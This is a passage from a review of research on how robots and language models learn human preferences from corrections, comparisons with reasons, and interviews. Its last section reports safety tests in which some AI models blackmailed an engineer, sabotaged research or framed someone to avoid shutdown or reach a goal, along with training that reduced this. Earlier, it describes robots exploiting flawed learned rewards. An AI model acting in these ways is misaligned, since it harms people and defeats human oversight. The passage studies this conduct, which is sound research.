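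The model made errors in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of maskings, with each type of edit tested in 105 separate trials. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one.

A second test followed a simulated robot arm through five corrections in a row. In the coffee version, the owner first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop appears, and the owner asks the robot not to spill on it. When the bowl and the laptop overlap, the owner tells the robot to forget the bowl. Then a phone lies over the laptop, and the robot avoids both, which satisfies the owner, although the robot's features include only the laptop. When somebody takes the laptop away, the robot carries coffee over the phone, and the owner has to object again. FLEX needed one or two corrections to learn the preset reward and kept it through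 all five stages, while the other methods got worse as features accumulated. The researchers designed the sequence to require all three edits, so the result shows that the simpler methods fail in such situations, but not how often those situations occur in practice.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features, on three different tasks, and saw the robot's current path beside a goal path that followed a preset preference. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, on understanding their intent and on leaving other things unchanged. Between FLEX and the method that only removes features, only the difference in understanding was significant. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each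 sequence. So FLEX can learn from ordinary phrasing, at least when people can see the goal path while they write.

FLEX ignores anything a correction says about weights, a limit the researchers admit. If the owner says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", nothing changes, because the laptop is already on its list of features. A correction ought to depend on both the features and the weights of the owner and the robot, but FLEX assumes that it depends only on the features. Because FLEX assumes this division of labour between words and demonstrations, its results can't confirm it. *TacStyle* (2026) shows that words can convey degrees. The system arranges a robot's ways of touching things along a scale, and a language model picks the point that suits the user's request. Its results suggest that users may have to label only the extremes, such as the gentlest and the most forceful.

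The second limit is that FLEX handles common preferences well but fails on personal or unusual ones. In the coffee task, the language model is given a description that lists the laptop as "rectangular, metal, electronic" and the phone as "lightweight, metal, electronic". A request not to spill on either fits a concern for metal things as well as one for electronics. The model picks electronics based on common knowledge that coffee damages them and that most people worry about this. But this owner may worry about the laptop because it belongs to her employer, and not mind a spill on her own old calculator. Nothing she said rules this out, but the robot will now protect the calculator too.

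### Steering and speaking at once

Abi Nader and colleagues let words change the weights directly. In their main task, a driver in a partly automated car steers away from a traffic cone and says something at the same time. Steering alone is ambiguous, because it also takes the car off the centre of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle. Their system, QuickLAP, updates the weight of each feature i by

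change in wᵢ = (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is how much the steering changed the feature, and μᵢ is the change in weight that a language model proposes based on the remark. σᵢ² is small when the model is confident in its proposal. Λᵢ is about 1 if the remark concerns the feature. Otherwise, it is very large, which keeps the feature's weight almost fixed.

Suppose the steering raised the cone feature by 0.5 and the model's proposed increase in the feature's weight is 2. If the remark is clear and the model's uncertainty is low (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.86, close to the proposed 2. If the remark is vague and the uncertainty is high (σ² = 10), the weight rises by 0.64, not far from the 0.5 that steering alone would give.

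In one version of the simulations, words only select the features, and steering alone sets the size of the change. The figures are errors in the learned weights after four corrections.

| Scene | Steering alone | Words select features | Words also propose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| A cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
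| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The claimed reduction of over 70% compared with steering alone holds only in the first two scenes. In the busier ones it is 23% and 35%. Using the words to select features always helped, and using them to propose changes as well added an improvement that was about as large or larger. In a separate task with a robot arm, selection lowered the error only from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method lowered it to 0.044. This counts against a strict division in which words are used only to identify which features matter.

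It is less clear that the sizes came from the words. Averaged over the four scenes, the error was 0.51 with steering alone and 0.17 when the simulated driver said "Steer clear of the cone." When the driver said only "Be careful", which names no object or amount, the error was 0.28, so about two thirds of the improvement remained. The language model also received a list of how the steering had changed each feature, and it had presumably learned that drivers care more about hitting cones than about leaving the middle of the lane. The simulated driver had the same priorities, with a weight of 20 or 40 for cones and at most 3 for puddles and lane position. When the researchers withheld the steering data, the model did much worse, especially with vague remarks. They didn't test the model with the steering data and no remark, which would have shown how much "Be careful" added.

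People were harder to learn from than the simulated driver. In simulation, QuickLAP did equally well when its formula dropped the steering term and relied on the language model's proposals. With 15 non-expert participants, that version had significantly higher error than the full one. The researchers had written the simulated remarks to match the robot's features, but real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", an instruction that corresponds to no feature. One driver told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Participants found QuickLAP more understandable and more collaborative than a system that learned from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

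### A robot that supplies the words itself

In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), the person only demonstrates, for example by packing a paintbrush into a bag, and a language model supplies the words. The model compares the demonstration with a path the person didn't prefer and writes down what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects turn up, the model matches each one to an object from the training data that plays the same role, or labels it a distractor. For example, it matches modelling clay to the paintbrush, so the robot can apply the reward function it learned for paintbrushes without further training.

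The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 objects and measured how often the learned reward picked the path the person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method at packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance tended to confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching them by the wording of their descriptions confused the paintbrush with a toothbrush.

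One of the weaker methods used the same language model without a statement of the person's intention. It often classified relevant objects as distractors, so the demonstrations must have provided information that common sense couldn't. The bag and drawer tasks support this, because each had two possible intentions (art supplies or reading material for the bag, valuables or electronics for the drawer) and the model had to infer the right one from the demonstrations.

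Three paintbrushes in a bag can't show whether the person wants art supplies, painting supplies or just paintbrushes. GIFT resolves this ambiguity by instructing the language model to avoid naming objects and focus on their categories. Amin, Dennler and Bobu acknowledge that the model's choice of level of generality varies unpredictably and that the robot has no way to decline when it is unsure. The person could have resolved the ambiguity by saying "anything for the art class".

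### How much the speaker contributes

If a robot can do this well without any language input, some of the success of systems that use language may have little to do with what the owner said. A language model supplies both an interpretation of the owner's words and a prior about people in general, and a better final score doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to an owner wanting coffee kept away from laptops and a 10% probability to an owner wanting it within reach while typing. An ordinary owner who truthfully says "Keep away from the laptop" adds only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits of information about that feature, while the unusual owner who says "Keep it close to the laptop" adds log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. So in an experiment with ordinary preferences, a system that barely uses what owners say can look almost as good as one that uses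 it fully.

Of these experiments, Masked IRL gives the best evidence that words themselves help, because its simulated owners were as likely to want the mug near the laptop as away from it. Beliefs about typical owners were therefore of little use, and the language model mainly contributed its knowledge of what "laptop" refers to. FLEX and QuickLAP used only conventional preferences. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

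A good prior could protect the owner who never mentions that coffee shouldn't pass their face, which Masked IRL's penalty fails to do. But it helps most when the owner is typical, and its errors are repeated in every household that uses the model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses such a prior to decide what to ask about. Its language model drops any feature that "a typical human" wouldn't consider necessary, so a robot using it would never ask an owner about a concern that typical people don't share.

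In the same paper, twelve people guided a real robot arm after it had named the feature it was unsure about, after it had shown them its current path, or with no explanation or preview. The learned reward improved only when the robot had named the feature. But that was also the only condition in which the researchers had set the algorithm to give the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. When they applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation did lead people to concentrate on the named feature, but most of the measured gain seems to have come from the extra weighting.

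Studies with 12 or 15 participants can detect large differences between methods when each person tries them all. They can't show that one method is no easier to use than another, or that a method works for people with uncommon wishes. As in the teaching games, participants were also conveying a preference they had been assigned, often with the correct behaviour on the screen. Masked IRL, FLEX, QuickLAP, GIFT and the study with the questioning robot all come from one laboratory at MIT, so it would be good for other groups to repeat them.

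A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of an owner's words from that of the language model's prior. Four learners would get the same demonstrations. The first would have no language model, the second would have the model but no remarks, the third would have the model and remarks from an owner with different wishes, and the fourth would have the model and the actual owner's remarks. Comparing the first and second would measure the effect of the prior, and comparing the second and fourth would measure what the owner's words add. The third would show whether any remark at all, such as "Be careful", makes the model act on its prior. *CarryOn* (2026), a system that remembers its users' habits from conversation, includes a similar control, in which the robot plans by common sense without access to those habits.

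Half of the owners would need unusual preferences, ideally ones they really hold. For these owners, the robot should do worse with a language model that isn't given their words than with no language model, and better than either when their words are added. If adding their words doesn't produce that improvement, the robot is acting on what a typical owner would want, and people with unusual preferences would be better off teaching it with demonstrations alone.

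## Experiments that attach reasons to comparisons

Suppose somebody wants a robot arm to fetch a box big enough to store toys. Every question shows the arm picking up either a large red box or a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red box. A reward for size and a reward for redness both fit these answers perfectly. If the robot learns the reward for redness, it will fetch the wrong box when it has to choose between a small red one and a large blue one.

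The example comes from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). (This is not the Hwang of Masked IRL.) More questions about the same boxes won't show whether the person cares about size or colour, because the two always vary together. A question about a large blue box would, but the robot has no particular reason to ask it. The person could tell the robot which one matters by adding "because it's larger".

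Researchers use the term "causal confusion" for this kind of reliance on a spurious correlation. Learners that receive the true reward can make a similar mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so agents trained by reinforcement learning could mistake running right for the goal.

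### Rewards that predict choices but produce bad behaviour

The concern about comparisons comes mainly from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of it. The researchers simulated three tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program compared paths using a preset reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

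| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour that the true reward had produced, so the robot's training was not at fault.

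The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. The true reward is roughly −|x|, so it falls as the spoon moves away from the mouth in either direction. But nearly all the paths in the data approached from the front, where −x gives the same ranking, and the network learned something closer to −x. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is about −10, but the learned reward is about +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

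In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joints had a slight correlation with high reward in the data, and the robot exploited it by spinning faster than in any path the network had seen. Accuracy on new comparisons doesn't reveal such errors because the new comparisons involve the same kinds of path as the old ones, whereas a robot that maximises the reward goes looking for extremes. Tien and colleagues even found that a reward with 99.5% accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. (The number of comparisons may also be misleading. It is exactly the number of pairs that 324 paths can form, so the network probably saw far less variety than the total suggests.)

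Random errors in the comparisons made the problem worse, as did leaving relevant information out of the reward network's input. When the network learning the feeding reward had no information about the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter. That would probably help in the reaching task, where removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the robot's behaviour. Asking would help less in the feeding task, because the spoon's position does matter and the network had only learned its effect incorrectly. A person would have to give a reason such as "because the spoon ended up closer to the mouth". In the scratching task, more data and a larger network both failed, but adding a ready-made feature for whether the robot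 had scratched the itch greatly improved its performance. People can easily name that feature, which the network had difficulty constructing from forces and positions.

### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues built a system called ReCouPLe that learns from comparisons with reasons attached. A neural network turns each path τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ), and a language model turns the description of the task into another list, θ. The reward is their product:

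r(τ) = φ(τ)·θ

This is the familiar weighted sum, with θ in place of the weights, except that the network has to learn the features. The language model stays fixed during training. It also turns the stated reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which ReCouPLe treats as a direction. It then splits φ into a part along that direction and a part across it:

φ_along = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_across = φ − φ_along

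Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way. A simplified case has two numbers per path, with ψ = (1, 0) standing for "the box is larger" and θ = (1, 1). Partway through training, the network's second number might have come to encode the colour.

| Box | φ | Reward along the reason | Reward across it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Small blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
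| Large blue | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small red | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An ordinary learner scores the large red box 4 higher than the small blue one, so the noisy-choice formula gives the person's choice a probability of 98%, which leaves the learner little to correct. But this learner would also rank the small red box above the large blue one.

ReCouPLe explains the choice using only the difference in reward along the reason. Here that difference is 1, which gives the choice a probability of 73%, so training continues to increase the difference. ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference across the reason, here (3 − 0)² = 9, which pushes the influence of colour towards zero. Without it, the larger box gets the higher reward whatever its colour. Another training term limits how much of the total reward can lie along the reason, to stop the network from moving all of it there.

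This is the strict version of ReCouPLe. A looser version allows differences across the reason but trains the network to make the difference along the reason larger.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that the first number measures size. If the larger box is always red, the network could use the axis for "larger" to represent redness and explain every choice just as well. ReCouPLe avoids this by learning several tasks together. In the experiments, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to place it in a bin, but the reason was "the cube is larger" in both tasks. Redness would predict the wrong choices in the second task, so only size fits both. The sentence helps partly because it shows the learner that the two tasks have something in common. The researchers did not test ReCouPLe on a single task, so the experiments do not show whether a reason helps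 when the colours never vary.

### Swapping the colours

After training, the researchers swapped the colours of the cubes and measured how often each learned reward gave the correct path the higher score; random guessing would be right half the time. Some learners received exact measurements of the cubes and the robot, and others received camera images.

| Learner | Pick, measurements | Place, measurements | Pick, images | Push, images |
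|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons from two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra exercise | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

Before the swap, every learner was right at least 83% of the time. The 16.7% accuracy on picking from images means colour misled the learner in five out of six pairs. The fairest baseline for ReCouPLe is the learner that saw the same two tasks without reasons. Compared with that baseline, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from measurements from 60% to 82%.

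The learner in the third row received the same reasons as ReCouPLe. It learned to predict both the choice and which path scored higher on the stated reason, but it could still use colour to explain the choice. It gained almost nothing from the reasons when it learned from measurements. ReCouPLe also lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed the penalty on differences across the reason. Its average accuracy on the two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% achieved with comparisons alone. The plain learners did poorly even though their task descriptions included the word "larger".

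So most of the benefit depends on assuming that whatever the person didn't mention didn't matter. A pragmatic listener makes the same assumption when it takes "Keep away from the laptop" as a complete list of what matters. The assumption was true here by design, because the two paths in each pair differed in little except the size and colour of the cube.

People may not need to give a reason every time. With reasons on only a quarter of the comparisons, strict ReCouPLe still scored 78.3% on picking. Reasons also seemed to help more than extra comparisons in this task. ReCouPLe scored 73.3% after 200 comparisons per task, while the learner without reasons scored 69.3% after 2,000.

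The gain shrank or disappeared in some tests. When the learners trained on measurements from four tasks, the strict version scored 77.3% on picking, a smaller lead over the 70.7% for comparisons alone, and it did worse than comparisons alone on pulling, with 86.0% against 90.7%. The loose version was usually no better than comparisons alone when it learned from measurements. With images from four tasks, however, both versions scored at least 96% on every task, while comparisons alone scored 53% to 87%.

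In another test, the misleading feature was the background colour, and the simulated person gave several different reasons. The loose version did better than the strict one here, scoring 79% and 90% on the two tasks, compared with 37% and 23% for comparisons alone. The strict version suits situations where one reason explains nearly everything, but a designer may not know in advance whether one does. Reasons also improved the score on a new task for which the learner had no comparisons, but only from 55% to 66%.

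### Where the reasons came from

No person gave any of these reasons. In the cube tasks, the researchers attached the same true sentence to every comparison. In the tasks with several reasons, a program calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the preferred path's lead, and then chose a component with probability

P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

where Δⱼ is the contribution of component j. If three components contribute 2, 1 and 0, the program gives them as the reason 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This allows for somebody who mentions a secondary reason, but the program always knows the true reward and never misremembers why it chose.

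The experiments therefore measure how much true reasons help, and the reasons people actually give may help much less. People sometimes invent reasons for their choices, and a false reason could do more harm than no reason. Suppose the coffee robot's owner chose a path because it avoided the laptop, but said "because it was quicker". Strict ReCouPLe would try to explain the choice by speed and would penalise any contribution from the laptop, whereas a comparison without a reason would have left both explanations open.

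When Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. All the paraphrases were true, however, and the researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

### Asking people for more than a choice

Several other systems have collected more detailed answers from real people. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks which features drove a choice. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* shows one path and asks how it should change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the robot chooses which path to show. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026),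 people compare two paths on several dimensions, which they can name themselves. Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about before the person chooses.

| What accompanies or replaces the choice | Who supplied it | Gain | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features that mattered | 12 people with assigned preferences | A more accurate reward from the same number of questions | No significant increase in time over plain choices |
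| A remark such as "move farther from the stove" | 10 people in each study | Ratings 23.9% higher than with plain choices, and 8.3% higher again when the robot chose the path | 11.3% less time per question than plain choices |
| A choice on each of several dimensions | Human annotators | 75% success, against 34% with one overall choice | About 1.85 times as fast per judgement |
| The feature to attend to | The robot, with 12 people choosing | Reward 13% higher after five questions in simulation, from better-aimed questions alone | Lower workload when the robot named the feature |

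These gains use different measures, so they don't show which design is best.

### Features that drove the choice

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* turns one explained comparison into many training examples. Suppose somebody prefers one mushroom to another because of its smell. The learner assumes that they would still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped heights, colours, or both. If mushrooms have six features and the person names only one, each of the other five can be swapped or left alone, which gives as many as 2⁵ = 32 comparisons. The learner only swaps values that appeared in that pair, because a more extreme height might affect the person's choice.

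The method helped most when only one of the six features affected the reward. However, the participants had an easier task than most robot owners. They calculated each mushroom's score from a written reward function, so they could find the reason for each choice in the calculation.

The evidence on effort is hard to interpret. A group that compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than a group that made plain choices. The group that also described the important features had more to do, but did not take significantly longer than the plain-choice group. With only 12 people per group, this pattern may well reflect differences between the people.

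### Remarks about what to change

People can make comparative remarks without first making a choice and then explaining it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* represents paths and remarks as equal-length lists of numbers. Adding the remark's numbers to the current path's gives an imaginary improved path, and the learner treats the remark as a choice of that path over the current one.

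The system first has to learn what the words mean, so it trains on pairs of paths with sentences that describe how they differ. These descriptions don't depend on what anybody wants. "Move faster" can describe a pair even if every user prefers a slow robot. After training, the system matched sentences to new pairs correctly about 85% of the time in one simulated setting and 83% in another. It could not interpret remarks about objects that were not in the training data.

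In the human study, a real robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a pan. The researchers told participants that the robot should avoid the pan, but let them decide how fast it should move. Each participant answered 20 questions with each method. Remarks took less time than choices, even including typing, presumably because people watched one path instead of two. Nine of the ten participants found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but only six found remarks convenient, compared with eight for choices. Ratings of the robot's behaviour also dropped from the fifth remark to the tenth, which the researchers could not fully explain.

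Hirota and colleagues found another sign that predicting choices well is not enough. In their simulations, the learner that used choices without remarks kept getting better at predicting preferences between paths, but the path it ranked highest got worse. Learning from remarks improved both. Then selecting each path by its expected information gain, much as other researchers select pairs for comparison, produced the further improvement in ratings.

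### Judging one dimension at a time

Choosing the better of two paths overall can be hard when each is good in a different way. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one recording it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. With Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator can prefer the second for hygiene and the first for the quality of the plating. A single network learns to score a path on any dimension given the dimension's name, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed".

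For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave about 1,477 judgements under 41 names, which the researchers sorted into six topics. A robot trained on these judgements succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, while one trained on about as many overall choices succeeded in two. Each judgement took less time than an overall choice because several judgements shared the same pair of videos. With five judgements per pair, the speed-up of 1.85 implies that each pair took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would for one overall choice.

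Annotators chose the names of the dimensions in only one of the four real-world tasks, the toast task. The researchers fixed the dimensions beforehand in the other three. Overall choices are badly suited to teaching one of those three, which was to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user requested. Without that task, the average success rates are 73% and 39%, so the advantage doesn't depend on it.

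Learning about each dimension separately can also help a robot overcome a misleading pattern in its data. In a simulated task, the robot had seen both fast and slow ways of putting a nut on the left peg, but only slow ways of putting it on the right one. After learning about speed and choice of peg separately, it put the nut on the right peg in 253 time steps, compared with 392 for a robot trained on a similar number of overall preferences.

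These judgements don't require people to give a reason for preferring one path overall, so they are less likely to give a false one. But the judgements don't show how much speed somebody would give up for better hygiene. In Freeform Preference Learning, the robot's operator sets a target score for each dimension, and inverse reinforcement learning would still have to find the weights.

### Naming the feature before the choice

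If the robot names a feature before the owner chooses, the owner knows what to judge, and the learner can attribute the choice to that feature without asking for a reason afterwards.

In the human study by Merker and colleagues, participants found the questions easier to answer with these explanations and better understood why they were being asked. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and the methods' rankings did not differ significantly. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest this is a real problem. When demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest.

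In the human study, the researchers also told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected. In a home, the robot would have to work this out itself, and in simulation its mistakes in doing so lowered the quality of its starting beliefs.

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of answering questions, in which people chose between paths, with that of an earlier group who had physically guided a robot arm after similar explanations. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for guiding, but the difference was not significant, and most of it disappeared when they left out physical demand. There is therefore little evidence that answering questions took much less thought than guiding the arm.

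## Language models as listeners: interviews, and explanation against example

The robots in these experiments could ask only about paths they could display and features they could name, but a language model can ask about almost anything and can often make sense of unexpected answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people about what they wanted and then predict their decisions. They call this method generative active task elicitation (GATE).

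Their opening example is somebody who says they enjoy articles about tennis. This person may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and a few sample articles might not show whether they would also enjoy tennis-themed satire. A written description can settle such questions only if the person thinks of them in advance, whereas in an interview the model can raise some of them.

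Li and colleagues describe a good method as one that minimises

α × cost to the person + β × disagreement

The cost could be the number of words the person types, and the disagreement is how far the model's predictions differ from what the person would decide. α and β set how much each counts. The experiments gave every method the same five minutes and compared the predictions.

### Three kinds of question

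Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the interviewer. They gave it the topic and the conversation so far, and told it to produce the most informative next question of a specified type.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| A case to judge | Would you read this article on yoga and mental health? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Open | What are your hobbies, and why do they appeal to you? |

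People could answer all three kinds as fully as they liked, and some volunteered reasons. GPT-4 asked one participant whether it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread from a large corporation to feed one's family. The participant replied that they would probably have no problem with that, but would object to stealing the bread to get back at the corporation. This answer contains a verdict, the reason for it and a verdict on a second case GPT-4 had not mentioned. A plain yes or no would have carried at most one bit of information on average.

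For interviews about articles, GPT-4 also had instructions not to assume that anyone's answer was complete, and to keep probing for other interests. A pragmatic listener, by contrast, assumes that an owner who mentions only the laptop doesn't mind about anything else. An interviewer needs that assumption less because it can ask what else matters to the person.

### What the model could predict after five minutes

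The study had 388 participants and three topics: which online articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. After the interview, each person judged new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

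Li and colleagues then subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no interview, to control for what it would predict about people in general. Most of the robot experiments lacked this control. The participants also had their own opinions about articles and bread, so the researchers didn't have to assign them preferences.

People disagreed enough for personal information to be useful. The average entropy of the answers to a test question was 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77% to 23%. Agreement varied widely between questions, and nearly everybody agreed on some of them.

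Interviews improved the predictions in all three topics. For articles and bread, the improvement was statistically significant with every kind of question, but for email addresses it was significant only when GPT-4 asked people to judge cases. Li and colleagues also compared the interviews with three other ways of conveying a preference:

- *A written description.* People had up to five minutes to write a paragraph about what they wanted. Interviews led to better predictions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every topic, though not significantly for bread.
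- *Random examples.* People judged articles drawn at random from a large collection of news. The researchers tried this only for articles, and interviews did significantly better, especially with open questions.
- *Varied examples.* An algorithm sorted the news articles into 15 groups and took examples from each group in turn. Interviews again did significantly better.

People rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions took the least effort. Interviews ran for the full five minutes, but people could finish their paragraphs sooner, so some of the interviews' advantage may come from the extra time. Each method had only 19 to 31 participants per topic, too few to show small differences.

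An interviewer might also change the preferences it is trying to learn, for example by making people think harder about them. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no such effect.

On the email topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. This may be noise, but some people didn't follow the rules they had written. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A literal listener would have ruled out that address. An interviewer that asked about a university address would probably have discovered the exception, which is a good reason to mix general questions with particular cases.

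GATE learns preferences but doesn't produce a reward function, which is the goal of inverse reinforcement learning. It records the person's wishes only in the interview transcript, which GPT-4 rereads for every prediction. The person can easily check what they said, but checking how GPT-4 interpreted it is much harder. Before a robot could plan with an interview about coffee and laptops, the answers would have to be converted into a set of weights or an equivalent.

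### Keeping track of the probabilities

GPT-4 was instructed to ask informative questions, but it didn't calculate the expected information gain from each one. Li and colleagues suggested adding explicit measures of uncertainty from active learning, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) applies Bayesian methods to this kind of conversation.

The expected information gain of a question is H(answer) − H(answer | w). Suppose an interviewer knows that someone likes tennis articles, and thinks it equally likely that they want only match reports, only coaching tips, or both. The interviewer's uncertainty is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

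Only people who want match reports alone would answer "no" to "Would you read an article about improving your serve?", so the answer provides 0.92 bits of information on average. The answer to "What do you like to read about tennis?" could in principle provide all 1.58 bits, but people who like both match reports and advice on playing may mention only the first one that comes to mind.

| How people who like both answer the open question | H(answer) | H(answer given w) | Expected gain |
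|---|---|---|---|
| Always mention both | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Mention both half the time, otherwise one at random | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 bits |
| Always mention one at random | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 bits |

In the last row, the open question does worse than the yes-or-no question. This may partly explain why yes-or-no questions did so consistently well against written paragraphs, which are in effect long answers to one open question.

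The interviewer can also use the calculation to decide whether to continue. In the middle row, someone who mentions only match reports has a one in five chance of also wanting coaching tips, so a follow-up question may be worthwhile. An interviewer without explicit probabilities might ask the same question, but it has no way to decide when more questions aren't worth the person's time.

This calculation needs a source for its numbers. The tennis example has three hypotheses and an invented speaker model, but a real conversation can bring up interests that the initial hypotheses left out. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, which causes the same problems as it did for the coffee robot. GPT-4's informal method avoids this problem because the transcript can contain anything.

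Testing such interviewers on real people is slow and costs money, so Li and colleagues tried simulating people by giving GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and having it answer in their place. GPT-4 imitated human participants well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Results from simulated users are therefore least trustworthy for moral questions, where a method for learning values most needs testing.

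Their tests with real people are also limited, because participants judged descriptions of articles minutes after talking about their interests, and nobody checked what they went on to read. A stricter test would have the model predict choices people made before the interview, such as the articles in their browsing history, since they can't adjust those to match what they told the interviewer. Li and colleagues expected larger models to be better interviewers, but they tested only one model, now more than three years old, so their results can't show how much better current models are.

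### Teaching a model with reasons

Companies that build language models also have to give them values, and they can do it by example or by explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Anthropic's models. This is not inverse reinforcement learning, because the values come from a text Anthropic wrote, Claude's constitution, and the models don't infer them from anyone's behaviour. But the experiments test whether a learner that hears the reasons for a choice behaves better in new situations than one that only sees the choice, and the same question arises with a coffee robot.

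The work was a response to fictional tests in which some models did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model took the harmful action in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. In most of their experiments, they gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the unfinished models underlying them. The initial training of both models ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the data for that training could not have included it.

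Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. For the next version, they told the assistant producing the examples to care about things like honesty, openness and established rules, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant in these new examples still resists the temptation, but it also tends to explain why. In one, it points out that changing the performance data would mean falsifying records, whereas in an example produced without the instructions, it mostly analyses its goals and the situation.

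In a third approach, the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. These conversations look much less like the tests, because the assistant doesn't have to act and has nothing to gain. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
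| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising people about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

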